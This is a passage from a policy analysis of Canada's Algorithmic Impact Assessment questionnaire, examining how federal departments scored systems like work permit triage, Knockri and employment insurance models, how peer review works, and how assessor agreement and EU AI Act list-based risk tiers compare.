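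When officials add questions, each existing answer becomes a smaller share of the maximum score. An answer worth 4 points was 3.2% of the previous maximum and is 2.4% of the current one. The most serious answers therefore count for less in each new version unless officials also raise their weights.

### The case for a fixed score

The designers had good reasons to want a score. Corriveau argued that standard questions would give researchers and civil society a consistent way to monitor and compare the decisions that departments were automating. He preferred an electronic survey to the long written assessments that governments had used before, and wanted departments to see where their risk came from and how they could reduce it. Ashley Casovan, who had worked on the Directive, also told a parliamentary committee that impact assessments needed a "standard", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

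The strongest of these reasons is that a fixed formula lets people disagree about specific answers. If a lawyer thinks the benefits office has underestimated the effect on claimants' health, she can change that one answer and see whether the level changes. She couldn't do this with a panel's overall verdict of "moderate risk". Changing answers also shows how easily the level could change. At 90 points, the fraud-flagging tool is only a few points above Level II, so its level depends on one or two disputed answers, which would not be the case at 110 points.

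Speed is a weaker argument for the questionnaire than it used to be. The form now has 106 questions, many of which require a written explanation, so completing it properly takes much longer than completing the early version did. It may still be faster than writing an assessment from scratch.

Identical answers always lead to the same risk level, but two departments can answer the same question differently, especially when they have to choose between "moderate" and "high" impact. In *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021), Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar who took part in consultations on the tool, says critics had pointed to the limits of a questionnaire as a way to evaluate anything and to the room for interpretation in the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since issued a guide to make the answers more consistent,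 according to its government wiki page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

McKelvey also saw a benefit for companies, since a low score could help legitimize their products. Suppliers therefore have an interest in the result, and they often hold the information departments need to answer the questions.

These arguments don't establish whether the tool assigns the right levels. Corriveau wanted to run as many real cases as possible through it to find out. More than six years later, Kaye (2025) wrote in *AI Governance on the Ground* that a more robust assessment would be needed to tell whether the questionnaire and its scoring work as intended. A useful test would be to have experts rate a set of systems without seeing the form, and then compare their ratings with the calculated levels. If the experts put a system at Level IV and the formula put it at Level II, the individual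 answers would show which weights caused the difference.

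## What levels government departments have assigned

Canadian departments have placed their systems low on the scale, at least in the assessments that are easiest to find. Web searches turned up the five in the table below, two at Level I and three at Level II.

| System | Department | Year | Tool version | Raw impact score | Mitigation score | Current score | Impact level | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
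| Work permit triage | Immigration | 2023 | 0.10.0 | 52 | 35 | 52 | II | Partial |
| Knockri recruitment pilot | Treasury Board Secretariat | 2024 | 0.10.0 | 33 | 37 | 28 | I | Partial |
| Public service pay assistant | Public Services and Procurement | 2024 | 0.10.0 | 54 | 37 | 46 | II | Partial |
| Employment insurance recalculations | Employment | Undated | 0.9.1 | 27 | 27 | 27 | II | Replaces a human decision |
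| Employment insurance workload | Employment | Undated | 0.10.0 | 30 | 29 | 30 | I | Partial |

The work permit assessment covers two tools for applications made from inside Canada. According to the Government of Canada's form, the tools sort applications by complexity and approve the eligibility of routine ones. An officer then checks whether anything bars the applicant from Canada, such as a security concern, and makes the final decision.

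Knockri, software sold by a company of the same name, scores recorded job interviews. It transcribes each answer, looks for descriptions of certain behaviours at work and calculates the percentage of expected behaviours the candidate mentioned. According to the Government of Canada's record of the pilot, the Secretariat planned to use it on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs, with a human resources adviser reviewing every candidate.

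Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers the pay assistant, which compares a public servant's pay file with the official procedures and recommends to a compensation agent how to resolve the case. The two employment insurance models predict whether recalculating an old claim would change the claimant's benefit.

"Partial" automation means the system supports an officer with assessments, recommendations or smaller decisions. Version 0.9.1 lacked this option. Departments instead had to say whether the system would replace a human decision, and the Government of Canada's results show that the employment department answered yes for its recalculation model. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, since 27 points meant Level II in the older version and 30 points meant only Level I in the newer one.

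None of the five assessments used the current questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's previous maximum of 126 points applied to the four newer ones, so Level II began at 33 points and Level III at 65.

### Levels at the immigration department

*CIMM* (2023), a written answer from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) to a member of Parliament, lists the seven assessments the department had published by then, all at Level II. The work permit assessment is on both this list and the previous one, so together they give levels for eleven assessments, two at Level I and nine at Level II.

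Of the seven systems, four use AI and three follow only rules that staff wrote. One looks for patterns of fraud, while others sort applications from visitors, spouses or sponsored refugees. Most of the tools that approve an applicant's eligibility leave the final decision to an officer. The exception is the tool for Ukrainians who applied for emergency travel, which also gives final approval to some applications, according to IRCC's page *Uses of technology across the department*.

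The questionnaire adds few points for replacing a person, so a tool that completes some approvals can have the same level as one that passes every file to an officer. In version 0.9.1, replacing a human decision added 3 points, the same as working in an area of intense public scrutiny. Level II also permits decisions without direct human involvement, so the Ukrainian tool did not need a lower level to operate as it does.

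IRCC also uses a tool that gives final approval to some electronic travel authorizations. It has no level because the department developed it before AIAs existed. IRCC lists an assessment as "in progress" for another tool, which gathers application information into one spreadsheet. That description fits Chinook, although the department says Chinook neither sorts applications nor recommends decisions.

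IRCC told the member of Parliament that nobody had found it in breach of the Directive and that it had received a perfect score on the Directive in the government's latest management review. This is weak evidence that its ratings are correct, because a department can meet every requirement for Level II and still have chosen the wrong level.

### Which systems are missing

Seven of the eleven assessments come from one department, and none covers several other systems that could do serious harm. These assessments are therefore not enough to conclude that departments never assign Level III.

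Veterans Affairs Canada has published assessments for a mental health benefit and for automation that supports disability benefit decisions, according to the Open Government Portal. It has a third for its Claim Summary Tool, which condenses medical and service records for staff who decide disability claims. A veteran could miss out on a benefit if a summary omits an old injury, even though a person makes the decision.

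The border agency has assessed ReportIn, an app for people subject to immigration enforcement, including some who must leave the country. The app checks a person's face and records their location so they don't have to report to an office (Biometric Update, *Canadian border agency launching immigration app with facial recognition, AWS tech*). Government of Canada records show that the federal police have assessed Griffeye, which helps them classify images and videos of child sexual exploitation.

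The portal's search listings give the department, date and keywords for these assessments but not the level, so anyone who wants to know how many received each level has to open every file.

The eleven assessments here could also leave out a few high levels by chance. If three of 28 published assessments were at Level III or above, a random selection of eleven would miss all three about one time in five. These eleven were not selected at random, so they are even less informative about levels than that figure suggests. They are better evidence of how departments reason, because each of the five full assessments includes written explanations.

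### How departments explain "little to no impact"

The questionnaire asks how a decision will affect people's rights and freedoms, their equality and privacy, their health, their economic interests, and the environment. Version 0.9.1 had no question on equality and privacy. Across the five assessments, departments gave 24 answers to these questions, and 23 of them were "little to no impact."

The immigration department made the best argument, writing that its work permit tools "cannot refuse or recommend a refusal", so they can only help an applicant. This limits the harm they can do, since the most likely result of a bad rule is that an officer has to examine a routine application.

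Still, an applicant whose case the tools wrongly sort as complex may wait longer for permission to work. Officers also see how the tools sorted each application, and the department relies on training to keep this from influencing them. Its quality checks test whether officers agree with the tools' approvals, so they can catch applications the tools approved too easily but would not find simple ones wrongly sorted as complex.

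The department also considered different outcomes for different questions, although the form asks about "the decision" each time. It considered only the tools' approvals when it rated the effects on rights, health and income. But it considered refusals when it estimated how long the effects would last, noting that a refused applicant has 90 days to reapply and answering that some effects could last for months or longer. If it had considered refusals throughout, it could hardly have answered that a work permit decision has little effect on someone's income.

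An older assessment, for the ArriveCAN app that checked travellers' proof of vaccination, relied on similar reasoning. If the app did not recognize a traveller's proof, an officer could check it by hand, so any error would be brief and reversible. This holds as long as the traveller reaches an officer and the officer actually rechecks the proof.

For Knockri, the Secretariat wrote that people's economic interests are "primarily driven by labour market conditions" and that the number of job openings stays the same however the government fills them. That is true of candidates as a group, but the question is about the economic interests of individuals, and one candidate may lose a job to another if the software misjudges an interview. The Secretariat also assumed that many candidates already had jobs, but that doesn't apply to those without one.

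The employment department gave the system's benefits as a reason its impact would be low. In the Government of Canada's results for the workload model, the same paragraph appears seven times. In it, the department says the model will reduce the backlog, "thereby easing the workload on officers", and let them concentrate on important cases. The department used the paragraph four times to describe the project and its advantages, then once each to explain why the effects would be brief, why the impact on rights would be low, and why the impact on equality and privacy would be low. The paragraph mentions neither rights nor privacy. The department also copied its explanation of the health impact to explain the environmental impact.

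Public Services and Procurement Canada also counted a benefit to staff, but in its case the benefit added a risk point. It gave the only "moderate" rating of the 24, for health and well-being, because the pay assistant would spare compensation agents some repetitive work and reduce their stress. Both departments could defend their answers because the question covers only the size of an effect, whether good or bad. A form meant to measure risk should include only questions about harm.

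The same department rated the pay assistant's economic impact as little to none, although the assistant helps to decide how much money people receive. It noted that the prototype ran on synthetic (artificial) data, but answered in the data questions that the system would use personal information in decisions that directly affect the people concerned. It seems to have rated the effects of the prototype but the data of the finished system. The assessment dates from the design phase, so the department can correct this in the second assessment that the Secretariat requires before launch.

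Only one of the five assessments, for the older employment insurance model, estimates the cost of a mistake in dollars. The department estimated that claimants who should have received a higher benefit would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. A critic can argue that $900 is a lot of money to someone who has been out of work, but has no similar way to dispute a paragraph about backlogs.

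### Who counts as vulnerable

The questionnaire also asks whether clients are "particularly vulnerable" and whether the stakes of the decisions are "very high". Four of the five teams answered no to the first question, and a different set of four answered no to the second.

| System | Vulnerable clients | Very high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Work permit triage | No | Yes |
| Knockri recruitment pilot | No | No |
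| Public service pay assistant | Yes | No |
| Employment insurance recalculations | No | No |
| Employment insurance workload | No | No |

Federal employees with pay problems are the only clients that a department called vulnerable. Foreign workers who need a permit to keep working and people who have claimed unemployment benefits are not vulnerable, according to the departments that serve them.

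This may be because the government's Phoenix pay system caused errors that left a large backlog of cases, so officials know that these employees have suffered. The employment insurance models, by contrast, handle terminated or dormant claims, and some of those claimants may have since found work. But the question concerns clients "in this line of business", which suggests the whole program, not just the cases that reach the model. Employment insurance serves people who have lost their income, so a plain reading would favour answering yes.

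The workload model scored 30 points. A yes on vulnerability would have added 3 points and a yes on very high stakes would have added 4, so either answer would have raised it to Level II. Neither would have changed the level of the work permit tools or the pay assistant, which are both well inside Level II.

Version 0.10.0 also includes a question about whether the system will create or worsen barriers for people with disabilities, and all four teams that used this version answered no. That is a strong claim for Knockri, which depends on transcribing speech and could make errors when a candidate has a speech impairment. The Secretariat noted that the platform had been tested for accessibility and that candidates could ask for an in-person assessment instead. These measures may solve the problem for a candidate who asks, but they don't help one who doesn't know that the software transcribed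 her words incorrectly.

All five teams answered that their algorithms would not be difficult to interpret or explain. The workload model is a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees. The method is easy to describe, but its result for a particular claim is harder to explain. In the form's safeguards section, the employment department answered that neither of its models could produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations.

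### Where the points came from

In these assessments, departments rated nearly every effect as "little to no impact", and most of the points came from the data questions instead.

Data accounted for 35% of the maximum score, but about 42% of the raw impact score for the work permit tools, 48% for Knockri, 60% for the workload model, 52% for the older employment insurance model and more than half for the pay assistant.

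The work permit assessment shows why. The department gave the lowest rating to all five effects on people and the environment, which added 5 points because even the lowest rating is worth a point. Connecting to other IT systems and drawing on several sources of data added 4 points each. If the department had rated all five effects "moderate", the score would have risen from 52 to 57, or 45% of the maximum, and the tools would have stayed at Level II.

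This makes the levels somewhat less vulnerable to optimistic answers than they seem. A department can easily persuade itself that a decision barely affects anyone's well-being, but it can less easily claim that a system connected to others is not. The disadvantage is that the level then mostly reflects how the software handles data.

It also helps explain why Level III is so rare in the known results. The pay assistant had 54 points before the deduction, the most of the five. That score included points for personal information, sensitive records, several data sources and connections to other systems, but it was still 11 points short of Level III. To make up the difference, a department would usually have to report that its decisions seriously affect people, which these departments almost never did.

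### Scores close to a threshold

If scores often fell just below the minimum for a higher level, that would be a reason to suspect that teams had adjusted their answers. Of the four assessments made with version 0.10.0, the workload model scored 3 points below Level II, and Knockri scored exactly the minimum for Level II before the deduction lowered it to Level I. The other two scores were far from any boundary.

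The mitigation scores look more suspicious, because Knockri and the pay assistant both had exactly 37 of the 46 points, the minimum for the 15% deduction. The work permit tools had 35. But two identical scores among so few assessments could easily be a coincidence, and the deduction didn't change the pay assistant's obligations, since it would have been at Level II either way.

A larger check would be fairly simple, because most of the published assessments on the portal are available as machine-readable JSON files. If many mitigation scores were 37 or 38 and hardly any were 35 or 36, that would suggest that teams were adding safeguards, or at least answers about safeguards, until they reached the threshold. The researcher would then have to find out whether the safeguards existed, because adding real ones to reach the threshold would be a success for the scheme.

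The Knockri assessment's level depended on a single mitigation point. With 36 points instead of 37, it would have lost the deduction and remained at Level II. One of the 37 points was for having carried out or updated a privacy impact assessment. But according to Government of Canada records, the AIA appeared on the portal on 28 February 2024, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat expected to finish the privacy assessment in April 2024. The Secretariat may have reasoned that work in progress counted. It later published a summary, *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*.

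The Secretariat received another point for removing identifying details from personal information. When the form asked for the method, the Secretariat wrote that it would delete the information after five years, or earlier on request. Deletion eventually protects people, but it doesn't hide their identities while the information is kept.

There is a bigger problem on the risk side, where the Secretariat answered that Knockri would not use personal information as input, so the assessment got no points for that. But the input is recordings of candidates answering interview questions, and the Secretariat treats those recordings as personal information in its description of the privacy assessment. The other four assessments each have 6 points for using personal information in decisions about the people concerned. With those 6 points, Knockri's raw impact score would have been 39. Even after the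 deduction it would have been about 33, or 26% of the maximum, which is Level II.

The pilot may well have been low-risk in practice, since an adviser reviewed every candidate and anyone could choose an in-person assessment. A different branch of the Secretariat runs the AIA scheme, so the staff who completed this form had better access to advice on the questions than most. At Level I, the Secretariat did not have to obtain a peer review of the software before using it, as it would have at Level II.

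## Checking whether a self-assessed level is right

At least one answer on the Knockri form was probably wrong, judging by the Secretariat's description of its own privacy assessment. Showing that a whole level is wrong is harder, because nobody can look up a system's true impact level. People can also mean different things when they call a level accurate.

People who call a self-assessed level right may mean one of three things. The first is that a second team with the same information would arrive at the same level. That would show that the form gives consistent results, although both teams could make the same mistake. The second is that the department's documents support its answers. Documents can settle whether a system uses personal information, but they seldom settle whether its effect on someone's health is "moderate" or "high". The third is that the system later does about as much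 harm as its level implies.

The harm a system later causes matters most to claimants, but it is difficult to use as a test of the level because the level affects how much harm occurs. A Level III system might do little harm only because an officer has to make the final decision and catches its mistakes, in which case its good record would be no reason to lower the level.

### Two assessments of nearly the same model

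The employment department's two employment insurance assessments come close to an experiment on consistency, because the same official completed both forms and the two models do nearly the same job. Both models identify recalculations that would leave a benefit unchanged, so the department can close those cases and concentrate on the rest. The first model received Level II, but the second received Level I despite scoring three points more.

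The table compares the answers in the Government of Canada's results for the two models. The results for the first model come from version 0.9.1 of the questionnaire, and those for the second come from version 0.10.0.

| Question | First form | Second form | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the area under intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes (3) | No (0) | −3 |
| What is the system's role? | Replaces a human decision (3) | Partial automation (2) | −1 |
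| Does it connect to other IT systems? | No (0) | Yes (4) | +4 |
| What happens if the department does not deploy it? | Not on the form | Service is less timely or efficient (2) | +2 |
| How does it affect equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy? | Not on the form | Little to no impact (1) | +1 |
| All other risk questions | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| **Raw impact score** | **27** | **30** | **+3** |

The three changed answers cancel out, so the questions shared by both versions total 27 points each time. The two new questions only add to the score, so the answers can't explain why the level fell. The safeguards can't explain it either, because neither model got the 15% deduction.

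That leaves the rule for converting points into levels. The maximum in version 0.10.0 was 126, so 30 points came to 24%, just inside Level I. The first form does not state the maximum for version 0.9.1, but if that version used the same percentage bands, the maximum must have been below 108 for 27 points to be Level II. On the newer scale, 27 points would have been 21%, which is Level I. If the older version used different bands, the cause would still be the conversion and not the department's answers.

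The model's relative score fell because officials added questions about more kinds of risk, and the department's answers to them avoided points. The department answered, for example, that the model would be very effective, that officials had considered alternatives to automation, and that it would create no barriers for people with disabilities. These answers don't change what a claimant loses when the model wrongly closes a recalculation, though a defender of the new version could argue that a model with few of the added risks should get a lower relative score.

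One of the department's answers did affect the second model's level. If the department had again said that the area was under intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, the model would have scored 33 points, the minimum for Level II. The form has no space to explain this answer, and the reason for the change is not obvious. The first model was a one-time exercise, while the second seems to be for continuing work. According to the Government of Canada's results, the program generates about 300,000 recalculations a year and had more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

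The new scale lowered the level, and a single changed answer kept it from rising again. Officials could catch the first problem by running a set of completed assessments through any new version before releasing it and examining every system whose level changes. For the second, they would need a rule requiring a department to explain any answer that differs from its own earlier assessment of a similar system.

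The change mattered in practice because Level II required a peer review and a plain-language public notice, and Level I required neither. The notice would have been especially useful here because, according to the second form, officers go ahead with a recalculation if a client asks about their file. This is a good safeguard for clients who suspect something is wrong, but most people won't ask about a recalculation they have never heard of.

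### Checking the answers against each other

Some errors can be found from the form alone. In the second employment insurance assessment, two of the department's answers contradict each other on an ordinary reading. The department answered that the model would connect to other IT systems, which added 4 risk points. In the safeguards section, it answered that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to the internet, an intranet "or any other system", which added a mitigation point.

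The contradiction did not affect the level. The model would still have been at Level I without the 4 risk points and far from the deduction without the mitigation point. In the first assessment, the department had answered that the system was closed and did not connect to others, so the most likely explanation is that it updated one answer and not the other. The contradiction still suggests that nobody compared the two answers before publication.

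The online tool could flag pairs like this automatically. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2023) applied a similar idea to organizations that use AI. It combined "statement questions" with questions about actual practice, such as how often an organization measures a model's risk to rights, and used the ratio between the two to judge whether the organization overestimated or underestimated itself. This kind of check catches carelessness and some boasting, but not a team that is optimistic in every answer.

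A more serious problem is that the accuracy figures in the two assessments don't show whether the model is useful. Both forms state that the model identifies claims with no change in benefits with 90% accuracy, and the first adds that only about 10% of recalculations lead to a change.

Suppose "90% accuracy" means that 90% of the claims the model labels "no change" really have no change. Since about 90% of all the claims have no change, the department could do just as well by closing claims at random. Every 10,000 closed claims would include about 1,000 that should have changed, some in the claimant's favour and some not. But the figure could also mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims. In that case the model could be very good or fairly bad, depending on how many claims that should have changed it also closes.

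The department could clear this up with a small table of what the model predicted and what officers found. It may already have suitable data, because the second form describes random manual checks of claims the model predicts will stay the same. The share of those claims that turn out to need a change, and the amounts involved, would be much better evidence for "little to no impact" on people's economic interests than a written explanation.

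### How peer review works

At Level II and above, a peer reviewer from outside the project is supposed to notice problems like these. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends allowing one to three months for a review. The department chooses the reviewer and supplies the documents, which can include the source code, bias test results and the privacy assessment. Reviewers check this material but don't have to reproduce the system's outputs. One expert is enough at Levels II and III, although the guide strongly recommends more. Level IV requires at least two independent reports.

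The reviewer first checks the AIA answers against the available information to confirm the level. If the AIA needs an update, the reviewer is supposed to stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies, because the level determines which requirements apply. The final report has to include a statement validating the level.

The reviewer's checklist is on GCcollab, a government collaboration site. Three of the checklist's nearly 50 questions are about the accuracy of the AIA. The reviewer has to say whether the department answered every AIA question accurately, whether the documentation supports the answers, and whether any discrepancies indicate a different level.

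This procedure should work well for facts. A reviewer who looked at a diagram of the employment insurance system would quickly see whether it connects to anything else. The procedure is weaker for judgements, since a reviewer who sees "little to no impact" followed by a plausible paragraph may accept it. A simple improvement would be to have the reviewer answer the impact questions before seeing the department's answers.

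The reviewer's background also matters. According to the guide, reviews need technical and ethical expertise, but one reviewer is enough at Levels II and III, and a data scientist may know little about how a refusal affects a family. The results for the first employment insurance model show that, under the older and looser rules, a department could meet the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, whose referees would have had no reason to look at the questionnaire.

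Reviewers are only partly independent. They can work for another federal institution, and the department can pay them. The Government of Canada treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that reviewers must disclose, and it warns departments that reviewing each other's systems could look biased. The department can also reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. The guide encourages but does not require it to publish those reasons. In some cases, the department can publish a summary of the review instead of the full report.

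It is unclear whether a peer review has ever changed a level, partly because the procedure would hide the change. If a reviewer finds a wrong answer, the department corrects the AIA before the review continues and publishes the corrected version. The review report only has to confirm that the AIA is accurate or that no discrepancies remain. A system that moved from Level II to Level III during its review could therefore look the same as one that started at Level III. Departments could fix this by also publishing the version they gave the reviewer.

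A bigger weakness is that Level I systems don't need a peer review. Reviewers can discover that a Level II system belongs at Level III, but they never see a system that a department has wrongly placed at Level I. The two most doubtful ratings in the known assessments, for Knockri and the second employment insurance model, are both Level I. An organization that borrows the Canadian method should have a reviewer check a random sample of its lowest-tier assessments, plus any that score within a few points of the next tier. These checks could be short, since they would only need to cover the answers, not the whole system.

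### The visa triage assessment

*Is This Not Enough?*, by Das and colleagues, examines the immigration department's AIA for the tool that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad, along with a published peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. It compares both documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The tool sorts applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of some of them, while officers make every refusal. The department placed it at Level II, the "moderate" level, and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", arguing that the tool only sorts applications or makes positive determinations and that it follows the law. Das and colleagues see a mismatch between this rating and the level, but the two can be consistent because the level is based on a total score, and a system can reach Level II mostly through its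 data.

The reviewers concentrated on the modelling. They praised the department's decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules that a person can follow, for its transparency. They looked at how the department handled the small number of refusals in its data, and supported its plan to retrain the model every three months. They also suggested trying more complex methods, such as neural networks, but the department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

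That exchange is useful for checking whether the model works well and whether officials can explain it, but it has little to do with what happens to people when the model is wrong. Das and colleagues describe the review as mainly about modelling methods rather than how officers make decisions, and they mention no challenge to the rating for rights.

A reviewer could have looked more closely at one of the department's safeguards. According to the AIA, officers do not know the sorting rules or see the system's analysis, so the analysis should not influence their decisions. But according to the review, the tool sends applications to the appropriate staff. If some officers receive mostly complex cases, they could easily guess how the tool sorted them. The department could test this by giving some officers a random mix of applications and checking whether they refuse the complex ones less often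 than officers who see only complex cases.

For the Reddit part of the study, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigrating to Canada and used software to group them into 42 topics. Three topics, with about 5% of the posts (roughly 160), concerned these visas. In those posts, applicants tried to work out why officers had refused them, how long they would have to wait, and when to apply.

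Das and colleagues conclude that official ratings leave out the harm done by waiting and uncertainty, which can affect jobs, weddings and the care of relatives. One person described a friend whose transit visa was refused for lack of money, although he had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later.

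Waiting is probably a real harm, but the posts can't show that Level II is wrong. Das and colleagues do not treat the posts as representative, and people whose visas arrive on time have less reason to write. Applicants also rarely mention the software. Officers refused the applications, and the long waits could result from the number of applications. The tool may even have shortened the wait for many people, who would then be missing from the complaints.

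Even strong evidence that delays harm people might not change the level, because raising the ratings by one step adds so few points. Evidence about applicants' lives can therefore show that an answer is wrong without showing that the calculated level is wrong.

The posts are more useful as a list of things to investigate. Since the tool is a decision tree, some pairs of applications should be nearly identical but fall on opposite sides of one rule. The department could compare how long those applicants waited. If the ones in the complex group waited two months longer, the sorting would be the most likely cause, and the department would have to defend a two-month delay to keep describing the effect as small.

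### Checks by people who can see the files

Outsiders with access to a department's files can check much more than readers of a published form can. A good example is the *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* by the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body that reviews Canada's security activities. The review examined whether the program was lawful, but the same methods would work for checking whether an AIA is accurate.

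The border agency screens passengers before they land, and part of the screening is automated. Software compares data from the airlines with "scenarios", which are combinations of personal characteristics and travel patterns that the agency associates with a particular offence. The software selects everyone who matches a scenario, and an officer assesses them further. Some of these passengers face extra questioning or a search when they arrive.

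NSIRA asked for the documents behind a sample of 12 scenarios, watched a live demonstration, and compared what officials said in briefings with the program's files. It concluded that 11 of the 12 scenarios lacked an adequate justification for the characteristics they used. For nine of them, the border agency could not find at least one of the documents it had cited. Four relied on information more than five years old, and the support for another included speculative claims from an opinion article.

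A questionnaire would probably have missed most of this. An agency can truthfully report that it has a process for documenting its reasons even if some of the documents are missing. A student in a 2023 experiment pointed out the same weakness in the Canadian AIA, which gives credit for having a procedure without specifying what the procedure should contain.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to be ready to provide documentary evidence for their AIA answers on request. A reviewer with little time could ask for the evidence behind five answers, two chosen at random and three chosen because changing them would change the level. For the second employment insurance model, the answer on public scrutiny would be an obvious choice.

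Access to files also has limits, because a missing document shows that an agency can't defend a choice, not that the choice was bad. NSIRA, for example, found that the agency's weak justifications created a risk that the scenarios were discriminatory, but it did not conclude that they were.

The results of the screening were also hard to interpret. In many of the scenarios, fewer than 5% of the matches led to an enforcement action or useful intelligence. A rate that low could be acceptable for a rare and very serious offence. To judge it, NSIRA would have needed to know how often random searches find something, and the border agency did not track those results. Any department that wants to defend its level later should start collecting this kind of comparison at launch. The random checks in the employment insurance program are a good model, provided that the department records what officers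 find.

NSIRA had more trouble checking the manual part of the program, in which officers chose passengers from flight lists and often left no record of why. Replacing a person with software does not always make decisions harder to inspect. An assessor who rates a system against the process it replaces should find out how well staff documented that process.

### How people complete assessments

None of these checks shows how much a level depends on who completes the form. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the Canadian case. Johnson and Heidari divided 38 students on a university course about AI and society into teams of three or four. In each team, students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the users. Each team spent part of an 80-minute class assessing an imaginary video chatbot, using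 version 0.10.0 of the Canadian form, a form from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or one from Microsoft.

Several students who used the Canadian form did not understand how it calculated scores or what they meant. One wanted to revisit a finished draft to see which other choices would have produced a lower score. That would help an honest team find out which risks matter most, but it would equally help a less honest team lower its score without reducing the risks.

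The forms also influenced what students worried about. After the exercise, half of them changed which value, such as fairness or safety, they considered most urgent for their product. Five students who had used the Microsoft form added stereotyping to their main concerns, while nobody who had used the other forms did. Two departments with the same knowledge could therefore notice different risks if they use different questionnaires. This is a reason to be careful about leaving out a question, even one worth only a point or two.

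Johnson and Heidari did not measure whether teams gave the same answers. The 38 students made up at most 12 teams, spread over three forms and two versions of the product, so there would have been only about two teams to compare for each combination of form and version. The students also lacked a real project team's detailed knowledge. One student who used the Microsoft form had the impression that its results could vary a lot depending on who completed it and when.

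Experienced staff have trouble with classification too. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large industrial company used an online tool to classify AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and those who explained why often mentioned a question that required knowledge of other EU product laws. In an earlier round with 11 people, only half of those who responded felt confident using the tool without help.

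In that earlier round, Schnitzer and colleagues noticed an error that could easily occur with an AIA too. When asked whether a system was intended for a prohibited purpose, several employees instead considered how someone might misuse it, which often led them to the wrong category. Employees were more confident when they had a clear description of what the system was for, and less confident when it had many functions or was still in development. A department could reduce this variation by agreeing on a one-page description of the system before anyone answers the questions. But confident answers can still be wrong, and the researchers did not compare the employees' answers with each other.

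### How often assessors agree

Several studies of related tasks did measure agreement. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60% of 30 cases and were within one step of each other in all but one. Most of their disagreements arose when the evidence was a written description instead of something they could inspect directly. Assessors are therefore likely to disagree about the impact section of the AIA, where the evidence is usually a paragraph written by the team that wants the system.

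The type of question matters as much as the type of evidence. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people independently sorted 87 requirements of the EU's AI Act into categories. They agreed most on which requirements were duties to keep documents and least on which concerned risks specific to AI, a question that took more expert judgement. They were classifying legal requirements rather than systems, but the AIA's data and impact questions differ in a similar way.

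Experts can also disagree because they want different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies to people with mental health problems. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the replies. The rest came from disagreement between the experts and from measurement error. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. Their disagreements were consistent because they held different views about what AI should do in mental health care, so better instructions would not have removed them.

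The most encouraging result comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which used a scheme built much like the Canadian one. Eight people rated 21 factors for each threat to a system for payments by AI agents, and the researchers calculated a severity band from those ratings rather than asking participants to choose one. The calculated band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases, and any two participants agreed about 92% of the time.

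The AIA may not produce the same level of agreement, because these participants practised on two examples first and rated technical threats rather than effects on people's lives. The 92% figure also makes no allowance for agreement by chance, which would be high if most of the threats belonged in the same band. Still, the result shows that a calculated band can be stable even when it depends on answers to many separate questions.

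How much disagreement matters also depends on how close the score is to a level boundary. Under version 0.10.0, two teams that differed by one step on all five effects would have scored about 5 points apart. That would not have changed the pay assistant's level, but it could have moved the second employment insurance model up to Level II. A department could show when a level is uncertain by publishing the range of scores its team considered reasonable. Readers who saw "30 points, with a range of 28 to 37" would know that Level I was uncertain.

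The Secretariat could properly test its own form with few resources. It could give eight teams the same documents for five systems, including two with scores close to a threshold, and have each team complete the questionnaire separately. It should then compare individual answers as well as levels, because the two employment insurance assessments had identical totals on their shared questions despite three different answers. Comparing answers would also show which kind of disagreement was responsible.

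A language model could make a similar check routine. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two researchers classified 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices under the AI Act, and their classifications matched a language model's in 85% of cases. Models have improved a great deal since then. A reviewer could have a current one complete the AIA from the department's documents, then look into every answer that differs from the department's. The matching answers would still need some attention, because the team that completed the original AIA also wrote the documents, and a model that relies on the team's explanations might make the same mistakes.

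## Setting tiers by list or by worst case instead of by score

A government can assign a risk tier without adding up points. EU lawmakers and the US government start from lists of uses they consider risky. In a federal pilot, Australian officials used a project's worst rating to decide how much assessment it needed. Dutch public bodies have tried a structured discussion that produces no score.

### The EU list of high-risk uses

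Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas, including employment, policing, migration and public benefits. (A separate rule covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.) The provider is the organization that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or uses it under its own name. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't take a system off the list just by having a person review its output.

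Since the provider describes the intended use, it could try to keep its system off the list by wording that description carefully. For products sold as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission counts high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose unless the sales material and technical documents consistently exclude them. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them. A company that advertises how easily its general office agent handles benefit claims would therefore be selling a high-risk system.

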